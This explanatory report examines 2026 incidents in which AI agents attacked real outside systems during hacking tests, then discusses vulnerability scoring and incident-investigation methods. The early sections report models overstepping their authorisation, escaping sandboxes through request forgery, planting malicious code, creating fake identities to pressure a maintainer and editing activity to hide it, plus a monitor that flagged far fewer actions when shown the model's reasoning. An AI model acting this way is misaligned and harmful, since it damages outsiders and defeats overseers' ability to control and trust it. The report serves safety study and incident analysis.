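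Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of the gap arises because only the copies were asked directly. That can't explain all of it, because in 72 per cent of its actions the original said that what it saw was part of the simulation.

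Another experiment tested whether the model carried on simply because it had already started. The researchers inserted a message reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

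July's most encouraging result came from the research model, but resampling undercut it. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might still have stopped later if its decisions were fairly independent of one another, but Anthropic doesn't know whether they were. When the company's name was replaced with a fictitious one, the model never backed off within ten actions. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it always did. The model was therefore sensitive to whether its target was real, but it seldom concluded that the target was real without help.

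One experiment replayed the research model from about the point where its target had shut down, with instructions that offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model gave up the task every time, within four turns. This result and the early Opus 4.6's eight attempts to quit suggest that some of the harm came from exercises that a model could neither finish nor leave. Many of the agents on OpenAI's message board had also been working on impossible tasks.

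Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already described its target as real, so it acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays whether or not a domain record showed that the business was several years old. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data rather than altering it. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. When asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75 per cent of the time, but when asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that nobody had.

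The original prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access, but didn't tell them not to use it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as a direct order not to use the internet. The Opus 4.7 results support this change, but the momentum effect means an instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough.

### How often the behaviour recurs in simulation

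Seven runs are too few to measure a propensity, so Anthropic built simulated scenarios and ran its released models through them. In the first, a misconfigured capture-the-flag task had no solution within its stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second scenario gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with exploits made easy so that it would test willingness rather than skill.

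| Model | Severely harmful action in the misconfigured exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

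Mythos 5 stands out in the first column, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in about three runs out of ten. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher figure in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic has reservations about the exact ordering because the results depend on details of the automated auditor, the AI system that plays everyone and everything the tested model encounters.

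The percentages don't measure how often these models would do such things in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear authorisation. Better auditing may not solve another problem: in every run with severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A model that harms people it has correctly identified as simulated hasn't shown that it would harm real ones. But Mythos 5 wrongly gave the same reason when it was acting on the real internet, so that explanation can't simply be accepted.

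Stated reasoning is doubtful evidence for other reasons too. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and their answers to follow-up questions change with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when told that the answer was a private note. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools sometimes invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

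A model's bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through the system it uses to review agents' work after the fact, and the system flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the system flagged about 50 per cent of them.

### Why Mythos 5 was worse

Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, but it identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released the more usable one. It is now reasonably confident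 that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment that supports this view, a copy trained from the same midpoint with more of these alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in imitation websites and programs, which may have encouraged models to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. It was right that nothing was real in those episodes, and the rate fell as training went on.

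Almost all the detailed evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. METR, the evaluator whose staff helped examine the Hugging Face attack, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the dates of the incidents.

### When the internet is open on purpose

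The best outside check so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had its own incident with Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately connected its test machines to the internet to measure what models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

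In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. (Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.) The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI discovered the activity only because the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, set off a general security alert.

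This connection was open on purpose, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The operator's mistake was a faulty prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

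In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, used a variant of resampling to examine the attack on the maintainer. When an agent's record grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

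After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic had stopped the model from using a real server by putting one blunt sentence in the output the model had just received. The momentum effect may explain the difference, since the AISI team's additions were in a summary of past work.

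Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would suffer. The six included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The exception was Opus 5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it behaved better partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in only three, all Anthropic's. Every model started from a summary of Mythos 5's work, with the attack already under way, so the experiment measures readiness to continue an attack better than readiness to begin one.

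### Two kinds of willingness

Models from other companies have behaved similarly. In the contractor's test that OpenAI described as involving no zero-day, a fictional target matched a real domain and the model attacked the real website, much as Opus 4.7 did. Google's Gemini also logged in to outsiders' systems during a test. In all these cases, the agents didn't have to defeat any containment to attack outsiders, so the attacks didn't show rare skill. The agents had all been given a hacking task, and in most of the well-documented runs they had met an obstacle to finishing it. Clear and recent instructions about scope usually reduced the behaviour, so how likely it is depends heavily on the setting. This is somewhat reassuring for operators who give such instructions, but it doesn't make the models' conduct acceptable when an operator forgets to give them.

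Anthropic's simulations suggest that willingness to cross a boundary and willingness to harm outsiders are separate traits. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70 per cent of runs and took a severely harmful action in 27 per cent of the misconfigured exercises. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary but took a severely harmful action in a third of those exercises. The comparison is rough because the two scenarios involved different kinds of work. Still, an operator who sees Mythos 5.1 stay inside its sandbox learns little about how it would act on a network left open by mistake.

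## Do security severity scores treat the two differently?

Security teams commonly rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vendors, governments and journalists all quote its scores, including those for the flaws in Artifactory. A zero-day and a forgotten setting get the same score if they give an attacker the same powers under the same conditions. But most misconfigurations never receive a score, so the published scores cover only part of what went wrong in 2026.

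### How CVSS produces a number

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. It released version 4.0 in 2023, but the published scores for Artifactory's flaws use version 3.1. The figure people quote is nearly always the base score, which covers the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and from one installation to the next. It has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it records | Possible values |
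|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
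| Scope | Whether the harm reaches systems under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed; a change alters the formula |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability (three metrics) | How much the attacker can read, alter and disrupt | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

No metric records when someone discovered the flaw, whether the software's maker knew about it, or whose mistake it was. Attack Complexity measures only how hard a flaw is to exploit, not how much skill it takes to find. A bug that expert reviewers missed for twenty years has low complexity if the exploit works every time.

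When Scope is unchanged, the formula adds two parts and rounds the total up to the next tenth, with a ceiling of 10:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

If an attacker can reach a weakness over the network and use it to gain full control, without an account or help from a user, its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The total, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

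This weakness could be an unknown bug in a program's login code or an administrator's console that somebody forgot to protect with a password. The inputs are the same, so the score is 9.8 either way.

If the attacker needs an ordinary account first, the value for Privileges Required falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability drops to 2.84, and the total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. If the attacker needs an administrator's account, the score falls to 7.2. The score therefore depends a good deal on the access an attacker needs, which is partly up to the operator.

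### Two scores for one flaw

One of the Artifactory flaws, CVE-2026-66014, has two different scores in public databases. The flaw is in how the program authenticates internal requests, and it can give an attacker more privileges than intended. The official record, MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), lists JFrog's score of 8.8, which assumes an attacker needs low privileges to exploit the flaw. The security company Intruder lists a score of 9.8, which assumes an attacker needs none.

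The whole gap comes from the privilege metric, since all the other metrics match. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) breaks the 8.8 down into 5.9 for impact and 2.8 for exploitability, and Intruder breaks the 9.8 down into 5.9 and 3.9.

The higher score, 9.8, is very probably from NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add their own scores to published flaws. Intruder doesn't name the score's source but labels it "Primary". Enginsight's *CVE-2025-14830*, a record of another Artifactory flaw, gives that label to NIST's score and lists JFrog's separately.

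NIST's *CVE-2026-66014 Detail* (2026) explains that its scoring relies on publicly available information, and JFrog had published very little. A NIST analyst who couldn't tell whether an attacker needed an account may have assumed the worst. Neither record supports the idea that JFrog scored an installation where everybody logs in and NIST scored one with the Anonymous Access setting switched on. The public description mentions only unspecified "specific conditions", not Anonymous Access. JFrog knows its own code, which is a reason to prefer its 8.8, although a vendor also has an interest in a lower score. JFrog and NIST have disagreed before. Intruder's *CVE-2022-0668* gives 9.8 to an older login bypass in Artifactory that JFrog rates as medium.

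The setting does matter for a related flaw. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail*, a logged-in user could make Artifactory send requests to any address and return the response, and so could a user without a login if anonymous access was on. The Dutch government's cyber security centre, NCSC-NL, lists this flaw at 6.5, with low privileges required. The formula gives 7.5 if no privileges are required. One setting therefore moves the flaw from medium to high, but a database publishes a single base score for all installations. Under version 3.1, scorers should assume the vulnerable configuration when an attack needs a particular one. That rule doesn't settle this case, because the attack also works without anonymous access for anyone who has an account.

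CVSS includes environmental metrics, which let operators replace any base value with one that fits their own circumstances. The token flaw that OpenAI's agents used in June scores 8.8 rather than 9.8 only because the attacker needs an ordinary account, and OpenAI had given all its agents one. A local score of 9.8 would have been reasonable for OpenAI, but nobody could have calculated it beforehand because nobody knew about the flaw.

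### A medium score for a possible way out

CVE-2026-65925 is another flaw that makes Artifactory fetch addresses it shouldn't. Akaoma's *CVE-2026-65925 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists JFrog's score for it as 6.5. The attacker needs an ordinary account and can read confidential data but can't alter or disrupt anything, so the impact subscore is 3.60 and the exploitability subscore is 2.84. Their sum is rounded up to 6.5.

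A medium rating seems about right for most companies, but a server that will fetch any address on request can give a sandboxed agent a way onto the internet. The base score doesn't reflect this because it rates the harm to a typical installation, not how much a particular operator relies on the server as a barrier. A scorer who thought the harm reached other systems could mark Scope as changed, which would raise the score to 7.7.

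It is not known whether OpenAI's agents used this particular flaw. OpenAI says they got online through server-side request forgery, the type of attack this flaw allows, but doesn't identify the flaw by number. JFrog announced four flaws of this kind on 27 July, and the IT company Thrive reports that JFrog declined to say which flaws the agents had chained together. Thrive thinks that CVE-2026-65925 and two similar flaws fit the escape, but this is an inference from the published descriptions.

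Other accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. NCSC-NL lists thirteen Artifactory flaws and states that an OpenAI model exploited them as zero-days. The consultant Hulea, in *Eight JFrog Artifactory zero-days, found by AI models that escaped their sandbox*, counts eight. OpenAI's report supports at least four and gives a CVE number for only one. OpenAI and JFrog may have found some of the rest in later searches.

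### What version 4.0 changed

Version 3.1 measured something close to novelty, but outside the base score. One of its optional temporal metrics, Remediation Level, left the score unchanged if no fix existed and multiplied it by 0.95 once the maker had released one. A zero-day with a score of 9.8 would fall to 9.4 when the patch came out. Few people published these adjusted scores, and FIRST removed the metric in version 4.0.

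Version 4.0 keeps a metric called Exploit Maturity, which records whether attackers have already used a flaw, whether somebody has published a working demonstration, or whether neither is known to have happened. It measures how far exploitation has progressed, not whether the flaw is new. A zero-day that agents used last week and a ten-year-old flaw that criminals use every day both count as "attacked". If the scorer leaves the metric blank, the flaw is also scored as "attacked", which is the worst case.

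Version 4.0 accounts for configuration more clearly. Its new base metric, Attack Requirements, records whether an attack works only when the vulnerable system is deployed or running in a certain way. For example, CVE-2026-66384 in Artifactory lets a logged-in user write data where it doesn't belong, but only "under specific remote-repository conditions", according to JFrog. An attack requirement lowers the score because a flaw that depends on an unusual setting threatens fewer installations. The effect is small for the worst flaws. One that anyone can exploit for full control of a system scores 9.3 without an attack requirement and 9.2 with one. An operator who has the unusual setting is no safer despite the lower score, and has to make the correction locally.

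Version 4.0 also replaces Scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. This should suit request forgery better, since a server that can be turned into a relay does most of its damage to other systems. At the end of July, neither NIST nor its Spanish counterpart, INCIBE, had a version 4.0 score for that flaw (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-66014*, 2026).

### Weaknesses that never get a score

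Severity scores go with CVE numbers, which insecure factory settings can receive but most operator mistakes cannot. So nobody will publish a score for the internet connection Anthropic's contractor left open, the login OpenAI's agents shared, or the credentials those agents found in a public dataset. Someone who reads only the scored weaknesses in the Hugging Face attack will think it consisted almost entirely of software flaws.

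NIST tried to fill this gap. In 2010 it published the Common Configuration Scoring System, which adapts an older version of CVSS to security settings. It separates settings that an attacker can actively exploit from those that passively stop a protection from working, such as one that turns off logging. An analyst could have used it to score the open connection. In 2012 NIST added a companion system for the misuse of legitimate features, which would have suited the message board that agents built inside Artifactory. Both systems are far less widely used than CVSS, and neither would have given a mistake a lower score for being familiar.

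Another catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, sorts flaws by the type of mistake behind them. It has classes for insecure defaults and for default credentials, so a record can show that a setting caused the flaw, but only if the person filling it in sees the flaw that way. On 28 August JFrog announced CVE-2026-82329, which lets a stranger become an Artifactory administrator "under default configuration". JFrog classified it as improper authentication, the same class as CVE-2026-66014, and that label doesn't show that the default settings were enough to expose a customer.

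Vendors sometimes change a default without treating the old one as a vulnerability. The Artifactory release of 5 September turned off remote plug-in installation by default, a change JFrog describes as security hardening. An operator who had turned the feature off in May, before OpenAI's agents used plug-ins, would have been following good practice, but no severity score would have prompted the change.

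### Predicted and confirmed exploitation

Three other systems take into account whether attackers are likely to use a flaw or already have. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next thirty days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used and that federal agencies must fix by a deadline. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads an analyst through a few questions about a flaw to a recommended response, which in CISA's version ranges from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

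The five Artifactory flaws below come out in a different order depending on which system one uses.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 base score | Did OpenAI's agents use it? | On CISA's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 (token renewal) | 8.8 | Yes; it matches OpenAI's description | No |
| CVE-2026-66014 (internal authentication) | 8.8 or 9.8 | Reported, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it | No |
| CVE-2026-65925 (request forgery) | 6.5 | Not established | No |
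| CVE-2026-66384 (data written in the wrong place) | 5.3 | Yes | Yes, from 27 August |
| CVE-2026-82329 (login bypass under default settings) | 9.8 | No known connection | Yes, from 2 September |

The flaw with the lowest score in the table is on CISA's list, and agents demonstrably used it. According to stack.watch, which tracks published flaws, only the last two in the table are Artifactory entries on CISA's list.

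CISA's public reason for adding CVE-2026-66384 is "evidence of active exploitation", according to its notice in viry.cz's *CVE-2026-66384*. CISA (2026) had used the same standard phrase in June for an unrelated product, and it doesn't show where the evidence came from. The timing suggests it came from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the company's technical report on 26 August. The report gives CVE numbers for two of the flaws OpenAI's agents exploited, this one and the published Linux flaw. CISA listed both the next day, along with a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*.

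This would also explain why the more severe token flaw is missing from the list, because OpenAI described it without giving a number. The link is still circumstantial, since the five references that SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) reproduces from the record don't include OpenAI's report.

If CISA did rely on the report, its evidence was of exploitation inside OpenAI's own research network. Some readers have taken the listing to mean more. *CVE-2026-66384*, a page by the compliance company Knox Systems, calls the flaw "actively exploited in the wild" and says it was used to get beyond an isolated environment. In OpenAI's narrower account, agents used the flaw to replace a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with their own, and OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement.

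The viry.cz page shows an EPSS score of only 0.01 for the same flaw, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't contradict CISA's record that somebody had used the flaw, because EPSS estimated that few others soon would. The low forecast is plausible because an attacker needs an account and an unusual arrangement of repositories.

In SSVC, the exploitation rating depends on what the analyst has heard by a given date. On 27 July, CISA's entry for CVE-2026-66014 listed exploitation as "none", although OpenAI had announced six days earlier that its models had used a zero-day to get out. The same entry marks the flaw as not automatable, meaning that an attacker can't reliably automate an attack up to and including the break-in. Analysts have mostly had fixed scripts in mind when judging this, and agents that adapt to each target may change many of these answers from no to yes.

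By contrast, CISA had marked exploitation of CVE-2026-82329 as "active" and the attack as automatable by 2 September, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329*. An attacker could take over any unpatched copy in its default configuration without logging in.

An operator's settings do affect some of these decisions. One version of the SSVC tree, meant for organisations that run the software, includes how exposed the affected system is. CISA's current directive to federal agencies likewise makes them responsible for judging each system's exposure to the internet. The SSVC tree has no branch for whether a flaw is new, and all three systems work badly for new flaws. EPSS can't produce an estimate for a flaw without a CVE number, and CISA doesn't normally list a flaw until it has a number and the operator can do something about it.

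Artifactory's published record gave operators little warning of its flaws. stack.watch counts no published flaws in the program in 2025 and 44 in 2026, but only one of those, with a score of 4.9, was published before 27 July. An operator who looked up the record in June, while agents were taking control of OpenAI's copy, would have thought Artifactory very safe. The count rose in the second half of the year because people and models went looking for flaws that were already in the code.

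### Chains and intentions

A score rates one flaw, but the agents in these incidents combined several. JFrog rated none of the flaws it announced on 27 July as critical, even though it warned about chaining them. CVSS allows an analyst to score a chain. Suppose one flaw gives a stranger an ordinary account, and another, scored 8.8, turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. An attacker who uses both starts with no privileges and ends with full control, so the pair scores 9.8. But someone has to notice the combination first, and OpenAI warns that agents can build attack paths that people miss "when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

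Even a careful chain score would leave out the links that aren't software flaws. In the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents used the published Linux flaw to take over one machine, then spread across the cluster partly through service accounts with more permissions than they needed. These details come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The Linux flaw has a CVE number and a place on CISA's list, but the excessive permissions that helped the agents spread have neither.

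Severity scores also contain no information about the attacker. A flaw gets the same score whether the attacker is a criminal, a student with permission to test the system, or an agent that has just written that its target is out of bounds. The weak passwords and open endpoints in Anthropic's incidents would not show which model stopped on recognising a real company and which carried on, so rating an agent's conduct requires a different kind of scale.

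FIRST tells users that the base score measures severity, not risk. Administrators use it mainly to decide what to repair first, and it was not designed to compare the ways an AI agent can break its bounds. Ignoring novelty makes sense for setting repair priorities. By the time an administrator reads about a flaw and its patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, and the patch works equally well whoever found the flaw and however long it took. Ignoring the attacker's motives makes sense for the same reason.

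This defence is sound, but it covers only the ranking of repairs. The 8.8 for the token flaw describes what an attacker could do to a company running Artifactory. It is not evidence of how much skill the agents needed to find the flaw, how willing they were to use it, or how careless OpenAI was to put the program within their reach. Even for ranking repairs, the score works best alongside a record of whether a flaw has been exploited. An administrator who sorted JFrog's August advisories by score would have put CVE-2026-66384, at 5.3, low on the list. But fifteen days after JFrog published it, CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it.

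## What should an incident investigation record about how the agent got through?

An incident report can record details that a severity score leaves out, such as the agent's instructions and how staff responded to the first alert. But accounts of the 2026 incidents often settled early on a single cause, usually a misconfiguration or an unusually capable model. Even when such an explanation is correct, investigators who accept it may stop looking too soon.

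### Stopping at one cause

When an incident depends on several failures, calling one of them the root cause is partly a decision about what to repair. Misconfiguration is an attractive choice because it is often an accurate finding and somebody can fix it the same day. Claude models broke into three organisations from test machines that Anthropic's contractor had left online. This would not have happened if the machines had been offline, if the models had stopped when they encountered a real company, or if the companies had used better passwords. In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to the set-up, but a month later it had to revisit its models' conduct.

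In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some agents misbehaved even when their prompts were sound, so correcting the faulty prompts would not have stopped them. AISI also lacked purpose-built monitoring of the tests as they ran, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and correcting the prompts would not have provided it.

Readers don't learn much about the operator from the label either. They learn that a setting was wrong, but not why it was wrong or why nobody noticed. If Anthropic and its contractor had done nothing more than disconnect the affected machines, the misunderstanding between them could have exposed the next batch.

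The opposite mistake is to dwell on the model's skill. Saying that an attack needed state-of-the-art ability suggests that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it, and readers overlook weak isolation. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack left roughly that impression. The new flaws were real, but an operator who relies on one program to keep agents offline has accepted that a single flaw in it may let them out.

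### Active failures and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, distinguished two ways people contribute to accidents. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, and its effects usually appear quickly. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or maintenance staff created earlier, and it can cause no harm for years. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

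In these terms, misconfigurations and zero-days are both latent conditions. An administrator created one and a programmer at a software company created the other, and neither does any harm until something uses it. The agent's use of the weakness is the active failure in both cases. For either kind, an investigator therefore has to explain how the weakness arose and survived, and why the agent used it. Staff can commit active failures too, as when OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

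Aviation investigators use a scheme in the same tradition, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It traces an accident from the unsafe act back through the conditions that encouraged it, the supervision, and the organisation's own practices. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI and sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and its standing instructions.
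- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent met, including tools with more access than the task needed.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

Factors from all three groups contributed to Claude Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package: the training tasks that Anthropic left out, the live connection and unregistered package name in the exercise, and the model's readiness to treat real evidence as simulated. Ezell and colleagues say the line between system and context is not always clear, and advise putting a factor in the group that is most useful for finding a fix.

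"Error" is too weak a word for some of this conduct, though. It fits a model that misread its surroundings, but Claude Opus 4.7 described a website's users as real and continued anyway. The aviation scheme has a separate category for violations, where someone knowingly breaks a rule, and investigators of AI agents need one too.

### Blameless reviews, and where they stop

Software companies often review outages through a blameless postmortem. The reviewers assume that staff acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. Managers don't punish people for what they disclose, because people who fear punishment leave things out. Reviewers taking this approach to 27 June would spend most of their time on what the responders could see, whether they felt able to stop an expensive run, and why nobody had told the leaders about the message board, and little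 on who said to carry on.

It would be a mistake to extend this courtesy to the agent and leave its conduct out of the review, because the developer can change how a model behaves, and every copy of the model is likely to share the fault. But the reason for protecting candour partly applies to the agent too. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. So a developer who trains a model directly against the reasoning that exposed an incident may lose the evidence that the next investigation would need.

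Companies can also become less candid. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Their report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so it provides independent evidence about the agents' behaviour but not about most of the latent conditions at OpenAI.

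### How close did it come?

Much of what agents did before July caused little visible damage, which makes it hard to know how seriously to take it. The nuclear industry has rated events of this kind for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after a 1978 review committee and the later Three Mile Island inquiry called for more systematic study of operating experience.

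The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants report abnormal events, and a first screening removes about 85 per cent of the reports. For the rest, analysts estimate how close the plant came to damaging its reactor core, using one of two measures:

- If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance and the failures that came with it.
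- If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, and nobody notices for three months. The added risk is 4 in 100,000 a year over a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000. A fault counts as a precursor if it adds a risk of at least 1 in a million, so this one is ten times the threshold. The threshold for disturbances can be higher at some plants. The NRC calls an event important if the risk is at least 1 in 10,000 and significant if it is at least 1 in 1,000, and reports significant precursors to Congress.

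The same calculation covers human errors and equipment failures, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant performed two operations they were not allowed to combine, and 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant drained into a storage tank. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 3 in 1,000. It put the probability at 6 in 1,000 for Shearon Harris in 1991, where failed valves and drain lines would have diverted emergency cooling water. Those equipment failures probably resulted from maintenance and testing that had left air in the pipes.

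The NRC rates the plant owner's failings in a separate programme, the Significance Determination Process. Each failing gets a colour from green to red based on the risk it added, whatever kind of failing it was. The NRC gave a white rating, one step above green, both to a 2023 generator failure linked to poor maintenance practices and to a 2024 oil leak from a failed gasket. This process normally covers one failing at a time. The precursor programme also covers faults that overlapped, which is closer to what investigators need for an attack chain.

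Separating the two ratings would let an investigator report how close an agent incident came to serious harm without first settling whose failing it was, which is partly a legal question.

### Counting the barriers that remained

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) needs less mathematics. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual, *INES* (2009), puts Three Mile Island at level 5 and Chernobyl at level 7. An event with no actual consequences can still reach level 3 if it weakened the protection enough.

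For many facilities other than operating power reactors, the rater works out the worst accident that could follow if every protection failed, then counts the independent safety layers that were left:

| Safety layers remaining | Worst case is level 5–7 | Worst case is level 3–4 | Worst case is level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

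Raters have to be strict about what counts as a layer, which should fail only about once in a hundred times it is needed. Two pumps that depend on the same support system, with no backup for that system, are one layer. An alarm counts only if people can and will respond to it in time, so OpenAI's alert of 27 June would not count. OpenAI's network controls and package store were not fully independent, because a flaw in the store was enough to get an agent past the controls.

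The count is the same whether a layer was missing because of a human error or a broken part. This fits the IAEA's principle of defence in depth, which is meant to protect against any single failure of either kind. The rater can then add one level for a common cause that disabled several layers, for inadequate procedures, or for a poor safety culture. In one of the manual's examples, a diesel generator broke down during a routine test, and staff didn't test the other two safety systems, though the rules required it. Both systems turned out to be working, so the event would have scored 0, but the IAEA raises it to 1 because staff broke the rules. Failing to learn from an event and then repeating it can also count as a sign of poor safety culture.

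Under INES, an operator's mistake can make an event more serious, whereas companies in 2026 tended to cite their misconfigurations as a reason for less concern. These positions don't directly contradict each other, because INES rates the state of a facility and the companies were mostly talking about their models. But a mistake that makes the model look less dangerous may also make the laboratory look more dangerous, and a report that mentions only the effect on the model is misleading.

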